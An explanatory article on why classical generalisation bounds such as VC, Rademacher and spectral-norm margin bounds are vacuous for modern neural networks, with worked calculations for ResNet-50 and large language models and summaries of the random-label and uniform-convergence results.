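# Why general-purpose generalisation bounds fail to describe modern neural networks, and what practitioners can measure instead

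## What a generalisation bound says

A generalisation bound is a theorem that limits how much worse a trained model can do on new data than on its training data. Such theorems come from statistical learning theory, which grew out of work by Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis in the late 1960s and by Leslie Valiant in the 1980s. For a long time they supported the advice to keep a model small relative to the data, so that its score on the training data would be a fair guide to its score on new data. But a modern neural network often has far more adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters, than training examples. It can fit random labels, yet it usually does well on new cases when trained on real ones. The classical bounds for such a network are usually vacuous, meaning that they are no better than a trivial limit, such as an error rate of at most 100%.

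### Errors, gaps and held-out data

*Explaining generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan, 2021) introduces the subject with a program that decides whether a photograph contains a cat. Suppose someone collects 1,000 photographs and labels each one "cat" or "not a cat". Training a neural network on them adjusts its weights step by step to reduce its mistakes on those photographs. If the trained network gets 20 of the 1,000 wrong, its *training error* is 2%.

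The user cares about the *test error*, the average error on new photographs from the same source (theorists call it population risk). Nobody can measure it exactly, because it is an average over every photograph the source might produce. Practitioners usually estimate it with a *held-out set* of labelled photographs kept out of training. If the network gets 40 of 500 held-out photographs wrong, its estimated test error is 8%, and its estimated *generalisation gap*, test error minus training error, is 6 percentage points. A night-vision camera would produce a different distribution of photographs, on which the network would have a separate test error.

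Each setting of the weights turns the network into a particular function from photographs to answers. The network's *hypothesis class* is the set of all functions it could represent, and training picks one of them.

### From one function to all of them

The held-out estimate comes with a simple bound. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities is likely to stray from its expected value. Apply it to the mistakes of a fixed network on $m_{\text{held}}$ held-out photographs and, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

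$$\text{test error} \le \text{held-out error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\,m_{\text{held}}}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of an unlucky draw of photographs. With 500 photographs and $\delta = 0.05$, the added margin is about 6 percentage points. The formula does not include the size of the network.

The 1,000 training photographs cannot replace held-out ones in the same formula, as Nagarajan explains at length. Hoeffding's inequality applies to a function chosen independently of the data, and training used these photographs to choose the function. For any single function, only a small share of the possible training sets are misleading, meaning that training error and test error are far apart. But the inequality does not identify those sets, so it allows a training procedure to return, for every training set, a function for which that set is misleading. For example, a network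 that memorised its training photographs and guessed on all others would have a training error of zero and a test error near 50%.

The repair is to ask for more: a training set that is not misleading for *any* function in the class. The lecture notes *Generalization* start with the easiest case, in which someone takes 100 randomly initialised networks, trains none of them, and keeps whichever fits the data best. For one network, the chance that the two errors differ by $\varepsilon$ or more on $m$ examples is at most $2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$. For a class $\mathcal H$ of $|\mathcal H|$ networks, the chance that this happens to at least one of them is at most $|\mathcal H|$ times as large. Set that total equal to $\delta$, solve for $\varepsilon$, and with probability at least $1-\delta$ every network in the class has a gap no larger than

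$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

The term $\ln|\mathcal H|$ accounts for choosing a network after looking at the data. It grows slowly, only tripling when the number of networks increases from 100 to a million.

This is a *uniform bound*, so called because it holds at once for every function in the class. The general form replaces the count of functions with some other measure of the size of the class. For every data distribution $\mathcal D$, and a training set $S$ of $m$ examples drawn independently from it,

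$$\Pr_{S}\big[\text{for every } h \in \mathcal H:\ \text{test error}(h) - \text{training error}(h) \le \varepsilon(\text{size of } \mathcal H,\, m,\, \delta)\big] \ge 1-\delta$$

The trained network is one of the functions $h$, so the limit covers it too, however the training went.

### Measuring the size of a class

Counting fails for neural networks, whose weights vary continuously, so theorists measure instead how flexibly a class can fit labels.

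The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, or VC dimension, is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can label in every possible way. *Generalization in Neural Networks* (2022), a survey, gives the example of 50 emails, which can be sorted into two folders in about a quadrillion ways. A class that can reproduce all of them has a VC dimension of at least 50. Some classes with a single parameter have an infinite VC dimension, so it is not a count of parameters. For neural networks, however, all the known upper limits on it depend heavily on the number of weights, according to *Recent advances in deep learning theory* (2020).

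Rademacher complexity measures how well the class can fit coin flips. Give each training input a random label of +1 or −1, find the function in the class whose outputs agree best with those labels, and average the agreement over many sets of random labels:

$$\mathfrak R(\mathcal H) = \mathbb E_{\sigma}\Big[\max_{h\in\mathcal H}\ \frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \sigma_i\,h(x_i)\Big]$$

For functions that output +1 or −1, a value of 1 means the class can fit any labels on those inputs, and a value near 0 means it can hardly fit noise.

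Either quantity can replace size in the general form. With the VC dimension, the limit on the gap becomes $C\sqrt{(\mathrm{VC}(\mathcal H) + \ln(1/\delta))/m}$ for some constant $C$. Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generalization bounds for deep learning*, note that this is the best possible bound of its type, up to the constant. A substantially smaller bound has to use more information than the hypothesis class and the number of examples.

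### Two worst cases

The general form contains the word "every" twice, and each time it lets in a worst case.

The first condition is that a VC bound must hold for *every distribution*, including cat photographs, medical scans, and data whose labels follow no rule. *Methods and Techniques of Complex Systems Science*, an overview of the field, describes the limit as set by the distribution a malicious adversary would pick. Rademacher complexity partly relaxes this condition because its value depends on the inputs actually in use, but it still covers every possible rule for labelling them.

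The second is *every function in the class*. The limit must be large enough to cover the worst function the network could represent, such as one that memorises the training photographs and guesses on all others. Training may never produce anything close to that function, but the bound does not depend on which functions training finds.

A uniform bound such as a VC bound gives the same limit for every network of a given design, whether it is a well-trained cat detector or has memorised nonsense. Kawaguchi, Kaelbling and Bengio (2017) point out in *Generalization in Deep Learning* that a trained network's generalisation gap depends only on the data distribution, the training set and the function the network computes, not on the hypothesis class. If two engineers get the same function from the same data, one with a small network and the other with an enormous one, the two networks have the same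 gap but different bounds.

The theorems are still correct. They show that if the class is small, the gap is small. As Kawaguchi and colleagues stress, the converse does not follow, so the gap for a large class could be small or large. Much of the surprise at networks that generalise despite their size comes from treating a small class as necessary for a small gap, when it is only sufficient.

### Typical behaviour

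An older alternative comes from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that predicts the average behaviour of systems with very many parts. From the 1980s onwards, physicists used it to study the typical error of a neural network under a stated model of the data. In their standard set-up, a "teacher" network labels random inputs and a "student" network of the same design learns from those labels.

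Martin and Mahoney (2017), in *Rethinking generalization requires revisiting old ideas*, work through the simplest student, a perceptron, which adds up its weighted inputs and answers +1 or −1 according to the sign. Let $\alpha$ be the number of examples per weight, and consider all students with test error $\varepsilon$. Each new example eliminates a fraction $\varepsilon$ of them on average, so a share $(1-\varepsilon)^m$ survives after $m$ examples. Bad students outnumber good ones at first but are eliminated faster. When the weights can take any value, most survivors, for small errors, are found where $\ln\varepsilon - \alpha\varepsilon$ is greatest, which is at $\varepsilon = 1/\alpha$, so the error falls smoothly as data accumulate. When each weight can only be +1 or −1, there are so few students close to the teacher, the perceptron that labels the examples, that beyond a critical value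 of $\alpha$ only the teacher itself survives and the test error drops suddenly to zero.

A VC bound holds for both perceptrons, but it only limits the error from above. In either case it falls smoothly as the number of examples grows, so it doesn't show the sudden drop in the error itself.

*Rademacher complexity and spin glasses* (Abbara, Aubin and colleagues, 2019) calculates both the bound and the actual error for some simple networks. With random inputs and fewer than two examples per weight, a perceptron can fit random labels perfectly, so its Rademacher complexity is 1 and the bound rules out no error rate. The actual error of a perceptron trained on labels from a teacher network is far lower. The paper also covers a two-layer network whose hidden units vote on the answer. Once data are plentiful, the bound for this network shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{\alpha}$ and the actual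 error in proportion to $1/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the number of examples per weight. Four times the data therefore halves the bound but quarters the error.

The comparison somewhat favours the physicists, because their student has the same design as its teacher and the inputs are independent random numbers, unlike the pixels of a photograph. Many of the calculations also rest on the replica method, which often lacks a rigorous proof. A typical-case result is informative to the extent that the real data resemble the model of the data, whereas a uniform bound needs only independent draws from one distribution. Martin and Hinrichs (2025), whose own theory in *SETOL* draws largely on the physics tradition, concede that neither tradition has proved particularly useful to people who work with neural networks.

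### Four jobs for a bound

Practitioners now rarely train a network just once, from scratch, on a single dataset. *Pretraining* fits a network to a large general dataset, which few organisations can afford to do. *Fine-tuning*, often done by different people, continues the training on a smaller dataset for a particular task. During training, engineers save *checkpoints*, which are copies of the weights at one point, and later choose among them. Someone who downloads a pretrained model may not have access to its training data, in which case they cannot calculate even its training error.

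People in these settings want different things from a bound, or from any other number meant to track generalisation, so a bound that fails for one purpose can still be useful for another.

A bound must be tightest when it is used to guarantee a level of error. A bound of 60% is no use to someone who needs an error rate below 5%. The held-out bound works well for this purpose, but it requires labelled data that could have been used for training.

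The same held-out bound is worthless as an explanation of why learning works. Nagarajan observes that it amounts to saying the network does well on unseen data because it does well on held-out data. Nagarajan proposes that an explanation should use no more information than the learner had. It need not be numerically tight, provided that it rises and falls with the real gap. According to *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022), the predicted gap should shrink with more training data and, ideally, grow with the share of corrupted labels. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) argues that experiments should determine whether a given bound behaves this way. A thesis, *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022), distinguishes a guarantee, which may be very loose and still be true, from a scientific theory, which must be open to refutation. A limit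 of 100% can serve only as a guarantee, because no experiment could refute it.

To rank models, a bound only needs to put them in the right order. Suppose the bounds for two checkpoints are 200% and 300%. Both are vacuous, but they are good enough for choosing between the checkpoints if the one with the lower bound reliably has the lower test error. The VC bound is poor at ranking models too, though for a separate reason. It rises with the number of parameters, while Valle-Pérez and Louis cite many experiments in which the test error of large networks falls, or at least does not rise, as parameters are added.

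Martin and Hinrichs want to know whether a particular layer of a downloaded model has trained badly, or whether fine-tuning has overfitted the model to a small dataset. Held-out error can show that something is wrong, but because it is a single figure for the whole network, it can't show which layer is at fault. A score calculated for each layer might, even without a theorem about test error.

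## Calculating a classical bound for a real network

We can count the functions a network can represent because a computer stores its weights with finite precision, not as continuous values. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) starts from the fact that a network is a program of finite size. A weight stored in 16 bits has at most 65,536 possible values, so a network with $N$ such weights can represent at most $2^{16N}$ functions. This number is enormous, but the finite-class formula uses only its logarithm.

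### An image classifier

The finite-class formula combines Hoeffding's inequality with the *union bound*, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is no more than the sum of their chances. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every network in the class satisfies

$$|\text{test error} - \text{training error}| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal H| + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}$$

Take ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier with about 25.6 million weights. Its usual training set is ImageNet, which has 1,281,167 training photographs in 1,000 categories. With 16-bit weights,

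$$\ln|\mathcal H| = 25.6\times10^6 \times 16 \times \ln 2 \approx 2.8\times10^8, \qquad \sqrt{\frac{2.8\times10^8}{2\times1.28\times10^6}} \approx 10.5$$

At 95% confidence, $\ln(2/\delta)$ is only 3.7, too small to visibly change the bound. The theorem therefore guarantees that the gap is at most 1,050 percentage points, but no gap can exceed 100. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang et al., 2016) reports a gap of about 14 points for another classifier, Inception v3, trained on the same photographs.

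Storing the weights less precisely helps little. *Basics of generalization theory*, a set of lecture notes from Princeton, discusses replacing each weight with an 8-bit integer, provided the network still works. For ResNet-50, that lowers the limit from 10.5 to 7.4. Even a single bit per weight would leave it at 2.6. More data would also lower the limit, but the 16-bit network would need about 140 million labelled photographs to bring it below 1 (100 percentage points) and about 14 billion to bring it down to 0.1 (10 points).

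With the existing photographs, the same formula gives a bound of 10 percentage points only if the class is small enough that $\ln|\mathcal H|$ is at most about 25,600, or 37,000 bits. The whole trained network would have to fit in a file of roughly 4.6 kilobytes, using a code fixed before seeing the training data. The 16-bit weights take up 51 megabytes, about 11,000 times as much. Attempts to certify individual networks by compressing them start from this calculation.

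### Held-out images

ImageNet also has 50,000 validation photographs that play no part in training. For one fixed network $|\mathcal H| = 1$, its logarithm is zero, and the formula at 95% confidence becomes

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2\times 50{,}000}} \approx 0.006$$

The held-out error is therefore within about 0.6 percentage points of the test error. The validation set is 25 times smaller than the training set, yet the limit is about 1,700 times tighter.

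The difference comes entirely from whether the network is chosen before or after the data is seen. The engineer finishes the network before looking at the validation photographs, so the bound has to cover only that network. Training picks a network after seeing the sample, so the union bound has to cover every network that training might have picked.

Held-out data lose part of this advantage once someone uses them to make a choice. If an engineer saves 1,000 checkpoints and keeps the one with the lowest held-out error, $|\mathcal H|$ is 1,000 and the margin grows from 0.6 to about 1.0 points. That is still a very good guarantee, but it holds only if the list of candidates is fixed before anyone looks at the held-out results. Zhang and colleagues met this problem when they trained Inception v3 without any safeguards against overfitting. Its test accuracy peaked at 63.2% during training and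 ended at 59.8%. They called the difference only a potential gain from stopping early, because confirming it would have required a fresh test set.

### Language models

A language model learns to predict the next *token*, a word or piece of a word, in a long stream of text. Suppose each token counted as one independent example and the loss, the penalty for a bad prediction, always lay between 0 and 1. With $r$ tokens per 16-bit weight, the size of the model cancels out and the limit is approximately

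$$\sqrt{\frac{16\ln 2}{2r}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{5.5}{r}}$$

The bound falls below 1 when there are more than about 5.5 training tokens per weight. Most large language models are now well above that ratio, contrary to the common claim that they have more parameters than training tokens.

The statement that neural networks are overparametrized was nearly true around 2020. *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* (2025), an essay written to correct it, gives the example of GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and about 300 billion training tokens. Developers were then making models larger while keeping the amount of data roughly constant. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) changed the practice. It found, from training over 400 models, that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion for a given amount of computation. Chinchilla, a model trained to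 test this, used the same computation as the earlier model Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the data, and did better on a large range of tasks.

The resulting rule of thumb is about 20 tokens per parameter. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) attributes the nearly constant ratio to the fitted loss formula, in which the benefits of adding parameters and adding data diminish at almost the same rate. But the rule only considers the compute used for training. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that developers deliberately train on far more tokens per parameter to get a small model that takes little compute to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the number of tokens per active parameter in models with downloadable weights had been growing 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and by August 2025 recent models used about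 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

The word "active" matters in that figure because some models use only a fraction of their weights for any one token, while the finite-class formula counts all of them. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* lists Kimi K2 at 484 tokens per active parameter but only 15.5 per parameter overall. The limits below use all the weights and assume 16 bits for each.

| Network | Weights | Training examples | Examples per weight | Limit on the gap |
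|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 million | 1.28 million images | 0.05 | 10.5 |
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion tokens | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 15.5 trillion tokens | 15.5 | 0.60 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion tokens | 20 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2-7B | 7 billion | 2 trillion tokens | 286 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3-8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion tokens | 1,875 | 0.05 |

Both assumptions behind these limits are false for language models, so the limits are not valid guarantees. They therefore don't support the conclusion in *Current Neural Networks Are Not Overparametrized* that well-understood classical theory applies to language models again.

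Tokens are not independent, because the next word in a recipe, for example, depends heavily on the words before it. A theorem that requires independent examples therefore has to treat a whole document as one example. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) notes that modern language models have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents. At 200 parameters per document, the formula gives about 33, which is worse than the result for ResNet-50.

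The calculation also assumes a loss between 0 and 1. The usual loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, and it has no upper limit. Hoeffding's margin grows in proportion to the range of the loss. A model that assigns equal probability to 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 11, and even if that were the maximum, Chinchilla's margin would rise from 0.53 to 5.8. Finzi and colleagues estimate that a typical training loss is only about 2. Their own bounds use a different inequality that allows for dependent tokens, along with compressed models and a cap on the loss.

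### Training on random labels

A classical bound could still be useful if it covered only the functions that training reaches. ResNet-50 could represent a vast number of functions, but training may only ever reach a small, well-behaved subset of them. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization*, call the size of this subset the network's *effective capacity*. Their 2016 experiments had already tested whether it is small.

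Zhang et al. (2017) used CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, with 50,000 for training. They replaced every training label with a randomly chosen category, so a photograph of a dog might be labelled "airplane", and trained four kinds of network with the same settings they had used for the true labels. The random labels have no relation to the images. If training could reach only a small set of functions, the networks could not fit these labels and the training error would stay high.

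| Network | Weights | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 100% / 85.8% | 100% / 9.8% |
| Small AlexNet | 1.39 million | 100% / 76.1% | 99.8% / 9.9% |
| Three hidden layers | 1.74 million | 100% / 52.4% | 100% / 10.5% |
| One hidden layer | 1.21 million | 100% / 50.5% | 99.3% / 10.6% |

All four networks memorised the random labels almost perfectly, while their test accuracy stayed at the 10% expected from guessing. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a retrospective on the experiments, reports that training took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as with the true labels. The networks could also fit images made of pure random noise. When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted every label, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels.

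On ImageNet, Inception v3 reached 95.2% training accuracy on more than a million random labels, with a test accuracy of 0.11%. *Regularisation*, meaning techniques that discourage overfitting, did little to prevent this. With two common forms switched on, training accuracy on the random labels was still 91.2%. One exception was a small AlexNet on CIFAR10, which failed to fit random labels when trained with a penalty on large weights. But it generalised nearly as well on true labels without the penalty (76.1% test accuracy, against 77.4% with it), so the penalty cannot be the main reason it generalises.

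A construction in the same paper shows that memorising takes few weights. It projects all the images onto a line so that each has its own position. The network has one hidden unit per image, and each unit responds only to positions beyond a threshold just before its image. Each unit therefore affects only its own image and those further along, so one can choose the output weights in order along the line, using each to correct the network's output for its own image without changing the earlier outputs. For $m$ images with $d$ pixel values each, the construction needs $2m + d$ weights, or about 103,000 for CIFAR10. The networks in the experiment had more than ten times as many.

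### Consequences for uniform bounds

A VC bound on the gap between training and test error has the same value for every data distribution, including one with random labels. On random labels, the small Inception network had a training error of zero and a test error of about 90%. Any valid VC bound for this network class and 50,000 images must therefore be at least about 90 points. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the actual gap was 14 points.

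Rademacher complexity depends on the actual images, but it is close to 1 for a class that can fit almost any labelling of them. For a task with two categories, the theorem in *Generalization* then gives a limit close to 100%.

Restricting the bound to the true distribution does not solve the problem either. *Basics of generalization theory* describes a thought experiment with two equally large samples from the same source. Sample A keeps its correct labels, and sample B has its labels reversed. A class that can fit any labelling contains a function that fits both, so it is right about every photograph in A and wrong about every one in B when judged by the true labels. The function has only one test error, which must differ from its error on at least one of the samples by 50 percentage points or more. The samples are interchangeable, so this gap is not the result of a rare unlucky draw. A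 bound on the difference between training and test error that covers the whole class therefore cannot be lower than 50 points.

*Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that effective capacity, which covers only the functions training can reach, does not solve this problem. Ordinary training found the functions that memorised random labels, so those functions are reachable too. Zhang and colleagues extend the objection to *uniform stability*, which measures how much replacing a single example can change a training algorithm's output. Uniform stability is a worst case over all possible data, so it also has the same value for true and random labels.

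The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes only that bounds based on a network's design alone are too weak. Sterkenburg and colleagues leave open the possibility that a very large class suits the particular kinds of data people give it.

The result also depends on having many weights per example. The CIFAR10 networks had between 24 and 35 weights for each image. A language model trained on 20 tokens per 16-bit weight has only 16 bits to store every 20 tokens, but 20 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 50,000 contain about 312 bits of information. It therefore could not memorise a random stream of that length, however long it trained. This makes the experiment much better evidence about image classifiers, and about fine-tuning on small datasets, than about pretraining language models.

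The most important remaining possibility is a bound that uses more information. Zhang and colleagues treat their experiment as a test for any proposed measure of generalisation. A measure that has the same value for true and random labels cannot explain why one network generalises and the other does not. The number of weights, VC dimension and Rademacher complexity all fail this test. Measures calculated from the trained network might pass, such as the norms of its weights, the margins by which it gets its answers right, or the size of the file needed to store it. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) favours file size, because a network with many weights may still have a short description.

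A uniform bound could also cover a smaller class, containing only the functions that training finds on correctly labelled data. This class would exclude the random-label networks.

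## Whether a sharper uniform bound can succeed

An obvious way to sharpen a uniform bound is to restrict it to networks with small weights and wide margins. A classifier scores each category and picks the one with the highest score. Its *margin* on an example is the correct category's score minus the highest other score. If the weights are small and the margins wide, many slightly different networks give the same answers, so the set of networks the bound must cover is effectively much smaller.

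### The spectral-norm margin bound

Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017), in *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, proved a bound of this kind for networks with weight matrices $W_1,\dots,W_L$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the draw of $m$ training examples, every such network and every threshold $\gamma>0$ satisfy

$$\text{test error} \le \hat R_\gamma + \tilde O\!\left(\frac{\|X\|_2\,R}{\gamma\,m} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{m}}\right)$$

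$$R = \Big(\prod_{i=1}^{L}\rho_i\,\|W_i\|_\sigma\Big)\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{L}\frac{\|W_i^\top-M_i^\top\|_{2,1}^{2/3}}{\|W_i\|_\sigma^{2/3}}\Big)^{3/2}$$

The symbol $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms, including the logarithm of the network's width.

- $\hat R_\gamma$ is the share of training examples with a margin of $\gamma$ or less. A higher threshold raises this share but lowers the next term.
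- $\|W_i\|_\sigma$ is the *spectral norm* of layer $i$, the largest factor by which its weights can stretch an input. $\rho_i$ is the corresponding factor for the layer's activation function, and equals 1 for the common ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. The product over all layers limits how far the scores can move when the input moves by one unit.
- The second bracket measures how far the weights are from reference matrices $M_i$, chosen before training. These can simply be zero. For each layer, the formula adds up the distances for each unit's incoming weights and divides by the spectral norm. If this ratio is $r$ in every layer, the bracket contributes $L^{3/2}r$.
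- $\|X\|_2$ is the square root of the summed squared lengths of the training inputs. It grows as $\sqrt m$, so $\|X\|_2/m$ shrinks as $1/\sqrt m$.

The proof again relies on counting, using a finite list of networks in place of the infinite class. Every network in the class has nearly the same scores on the training inputs as some network on the list. Wider margins allow a coarser and therefore shorter list, and the logarithm of its length replaces $\ln|\mathcal H|$.

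The formula has to include both margins and norms. Multiplying the last layer's weights by ten makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction, so, as Nagarajan explains, dividing by the margin alone would not give a valid bound. Including the last layer's spectral norm, which also grows tenfold, cancels the change.

The bound looked promising because it passed the random-label test. Bartlett and colleagues trained AlexNet on CIFAR10 with true and with random labels. The raw margins were similar, but after dividing them by $R$ and the size of the inputs, the researchers found clearly smaller margins for the random labels. The product of spectral norms kept growing during training after the generalisation gap had levelled off, and dividing by the margin removed that growth.

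The bound was less promising as a guarantee because it multiplies the layers' spectral norms. Five layers with a spectral norm of 2 contribute a factor of 32, and fifty such layers contribute about $10^{15}$.

### Worse bounds with more data

In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) tested how such bounds change with the amount of training data. They trained five-layer networks, 1,024 units wide, on 128 to 32,768 MNIST images of handwritten digits. Each training step used a single image, and training stopped once 99% of the training images had a margin of at least 10.

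| Quantity | Growth with training set size $m$ | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Test error | $m^{-0.43}$ | falls by 26% |
| Distance of the weights from their starting values | at least $m^{0.4}$ | rises by at least 32% |
| Product of spectral norms | about $m$ | doubles |
| Spectral-norm bounds | at least $m^{0.68}$ | rise by at least 60% |

As the training set grew across the whole range, test error fell about elevenfold while the bounds rose more than fortyfold. The bounds rose because the norms in the numerator grew faster than the $\sqrt m$ in the denominator. A bound that rises with more data has a worse fault than looseness, and even the VC bound does not have this fault.

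Raising the threshold $\gamma$ did not remove the growth. Measuring distance from a better centre than the starting weights would not help either, because two networks trained from the same start on separate training sets also ended up further apart as those sets grew. The bounds behaved better with larger batches, and practitioners rarely train on one image at a time, so these exponents may not carry over to ordinary training runs.

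### A class of good classifiers with no useful bound

Nagarajan and Kolter then asked whether a better choice of function class could make the method work. To get the smallest class that could still work, they set aside an unlucky share $\delta$ of all possible training sets and kept only the functions that training finds on the rest. A *two-sided* uniform bound limits the difference between test error and error on a training set in both directions. No such bound can be smaller than the largest difference across all pairings of a retained function with a retained training set.

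They constructed a linear classifier for which even this value is close to 100%. The label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and each input has two parts. The signal is $x_1 = 2yu$, where $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$. The noise $x_2$ consists of $D$ independent Gaussian numbers with variance $32/D$, where $D$ is much larger than $m$. Training starts from zero and takes one gradient step, which gives the weights

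$$w_1 = 2mu, \qquad w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^m y^{(i)}x_2^{(i)}$$

The classifier is right when $y(w_1\cdot x_1 + w_2\cdot x_2)$ is positive. The signal always contributes $4m\|u\|^2 = 4$ to this total, but the noise's contribution varies.

| Example | Signal | Noise | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 | right |
| New example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 | right |
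| Training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 | wrong |

The noise in each training example is part of $w_2$, so it contributes its own squared length, about 32. The noise in a new example contributes almost nothing, because with so many dimensions it is almost perpendicular to $w_2$.

The proof has four steps:

1. Take a training set $S$ and reverse the noise in every example to get $S'$. Gaussian noise is symmetric, so $S'$ is exactly as likely as $S$.
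2. The classifier trained on $S$ has a test error below some small $\varepsilon$, but it gets every example in $S'$ wrong.
3. The bound may ignore a share $\delta$ of training sets, but they must be the same sets for every function. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, this removes $S$ in at most a quarter of cases and $S'$ in at most another quarter. In at least half of all cases, both remain.
4. The class therefore contains a classifier trained on some $S$ whose partner $S'$ also remains. Its test error is below $\varepsilon$ and its error on $S'$ is 100%, so the bound must be at least $1-\varepsilon$.

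A classifier trained on $S'$ does well both on $S'$ and on new data. $S'$ is a bad sample only for the classifier trained on $S$. Every classifier has a different bad sample, so no single list of excluded samples can remove them all. Restricting the class to accurate functions does not help either, because every function in it already has a test error below $\varepsilon$.

Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a neural network. They drew points from two 1,000-dimensional spheres, of radius 1 and 1.1, and trained a two-layer ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units to classify which sphere each point came from. Test error fell roughly as $1/\sqrt m$. They then moved each training point to the other sphere and swapped its label. The network misclassified all of these points, even when there were about 60,000. Its decision boundary lay between the spheres in most places but bulged around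 the training points.

"Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning" conjectures that deep networks in general learn a decision boundary that is simple overall but has tiny irregularities near the training data. The paper's sphere experiment supports this, but it used artificial data. The results leave open whether explicit regularisation would make a uniform bound work.

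### Bounds in one direction

The failure in the linear example would not harm a user, because the classifier does worse on $S'$ than on new data. A *one-sided* bound only limits how far test error can exceed training error, so it need not cover this case. Nagarajan and Kolter acknowledge that their theorem does not apply to such bounds, though they argue that existing proof techniques are all two-sided in effect.

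*Max-Margin Works while Large Margin Fails* (Glasgow, Wei and colleagues, 2022) extended the result to one-sided bounds, with the added condition that the same bound must work for two data sources with opposite labelling rules. This requirement is mild, since someone who already knew the correct rule would not need to learn it.

The numbers above show why the condition matters. Suppose we keep the noise and labels in $S$ but reverse the signal, as if the data came from the opposite source. A classifier trained on these examples scores about $-4+32=28$ on the original $S$, so it gets every example right. On new data from the original source, it scores about $-4$ and gets nearly everything wrong. A class that serves both sources has to include this classifier, whose error on new data is nearly 100 percentage points higher than its error on $S$.

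Glasgow and colleagues studied classifiers with nearly the widest possible margin, in a linear problem and a two-layer network. They proved that in both, there is a range of signal strengths where these classifiers have almost no test error but every one-sided uniform bound is vacuous. For the network, this range exists only with an activation function steeper than ReLU. In this range, bounds that shrink as a power of the margin can't guarantee a test error below some constant either, even for the classifier with the widest margin, because another classifier with half that margin may not generalise at all.

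The same paper also proves that any classifier whose margin is close enough to the maximum achievable on the data generalises well in this range. The proof depends on how close the margin is to that maximum, which a standard margin bound does not take into account.

### Bounds that are tight everywhere

A bound is *tight* if it is close to the actual test error. *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues, 2023) studies the more demanding requirement that a bound be *uniformly tight*, meaning tight for every combination of learning algorithm and data distribution.

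Their first theorem covers any formula that estimates test error using only the training set, the learned function and the hypothesis class. If the class has VC dimension $d$ and the training set has at most $d/2$ examples, the estimate is off by at least about 12.5 percentage points for roughly half of the combinations in their construction.

The proof compares two algorithms on $d$ images that functions in the class can label in every possible way. The true labels are chosen at random, and at most half of the images are used for training. One algorithm ignores the data and always returns the same function, which happens to match the true labels, so its test error is zero. The other picks at random among the functions that fit the training data. It gets about half of the unseen images wrong, and these make up at least half of the total, so its test error is at least about 25%. In both cases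 the formula's only inputs are a training set and a function that fits it perfectly, which don't identify the algorithm that produced the function. An estimate of 12.5% would be off by 12.5 points for the first algorithm and by at least about 12.5 points for the second.

A formula that also uses the algorithm can avoid this problem, since it is easy to estimate the error of an algorithm that ignores its data. But the second theorem shows that when there is too little data to learn every rule in a class, an algorithm that learns some of the rules well cannot have an error estimate that is accurate for all of them.

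Parity functions, which indicate whether the number of ones among certain input bits is odd, illustrate the trade-off. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of all inputs. With fewer examples than bits, several parity functions fit the data, and an algorithm has to favour some of them. If the true function is one it favours, it can do well. Otherwise its error is 50%, even though the training data may look the same in both cases. For the algorithms that Gastpar and colleagues study, any estimate of the error is off by at least 25 percentage points with probability above 14% for some parity function, even if the estimate uses a complete description of the algorithm. In a version with 11 categories, the chance of being off by about 45 points exceeds 40%, which is only slightly better than a coin flip.

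These theorems cover many labellings with no pattern, and someone who classifies photographs does not need a tight bound for those. Gastpar and colleagues acknowledge this objection and note that researchers disagree about which published bounds the theorems apply to. They recommend that anyone proposing a bound state the distributions for which it is tight, or make an explicit assumption about the algorithm.

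### What the theorems exclude

| Result | Excluded | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Nagarajan and Kolter | A useful two-sided uniform bound in their examples, even over only the functions that training finds | One-sided bounds; bounds for other data or for training with explicit regularisation |
| Glasgow and colleagues | In their two problems, useful one-sided uniform bounds and standard margin bounds that must work for opposite labelling rules | Bounds for nearly maximal margins |
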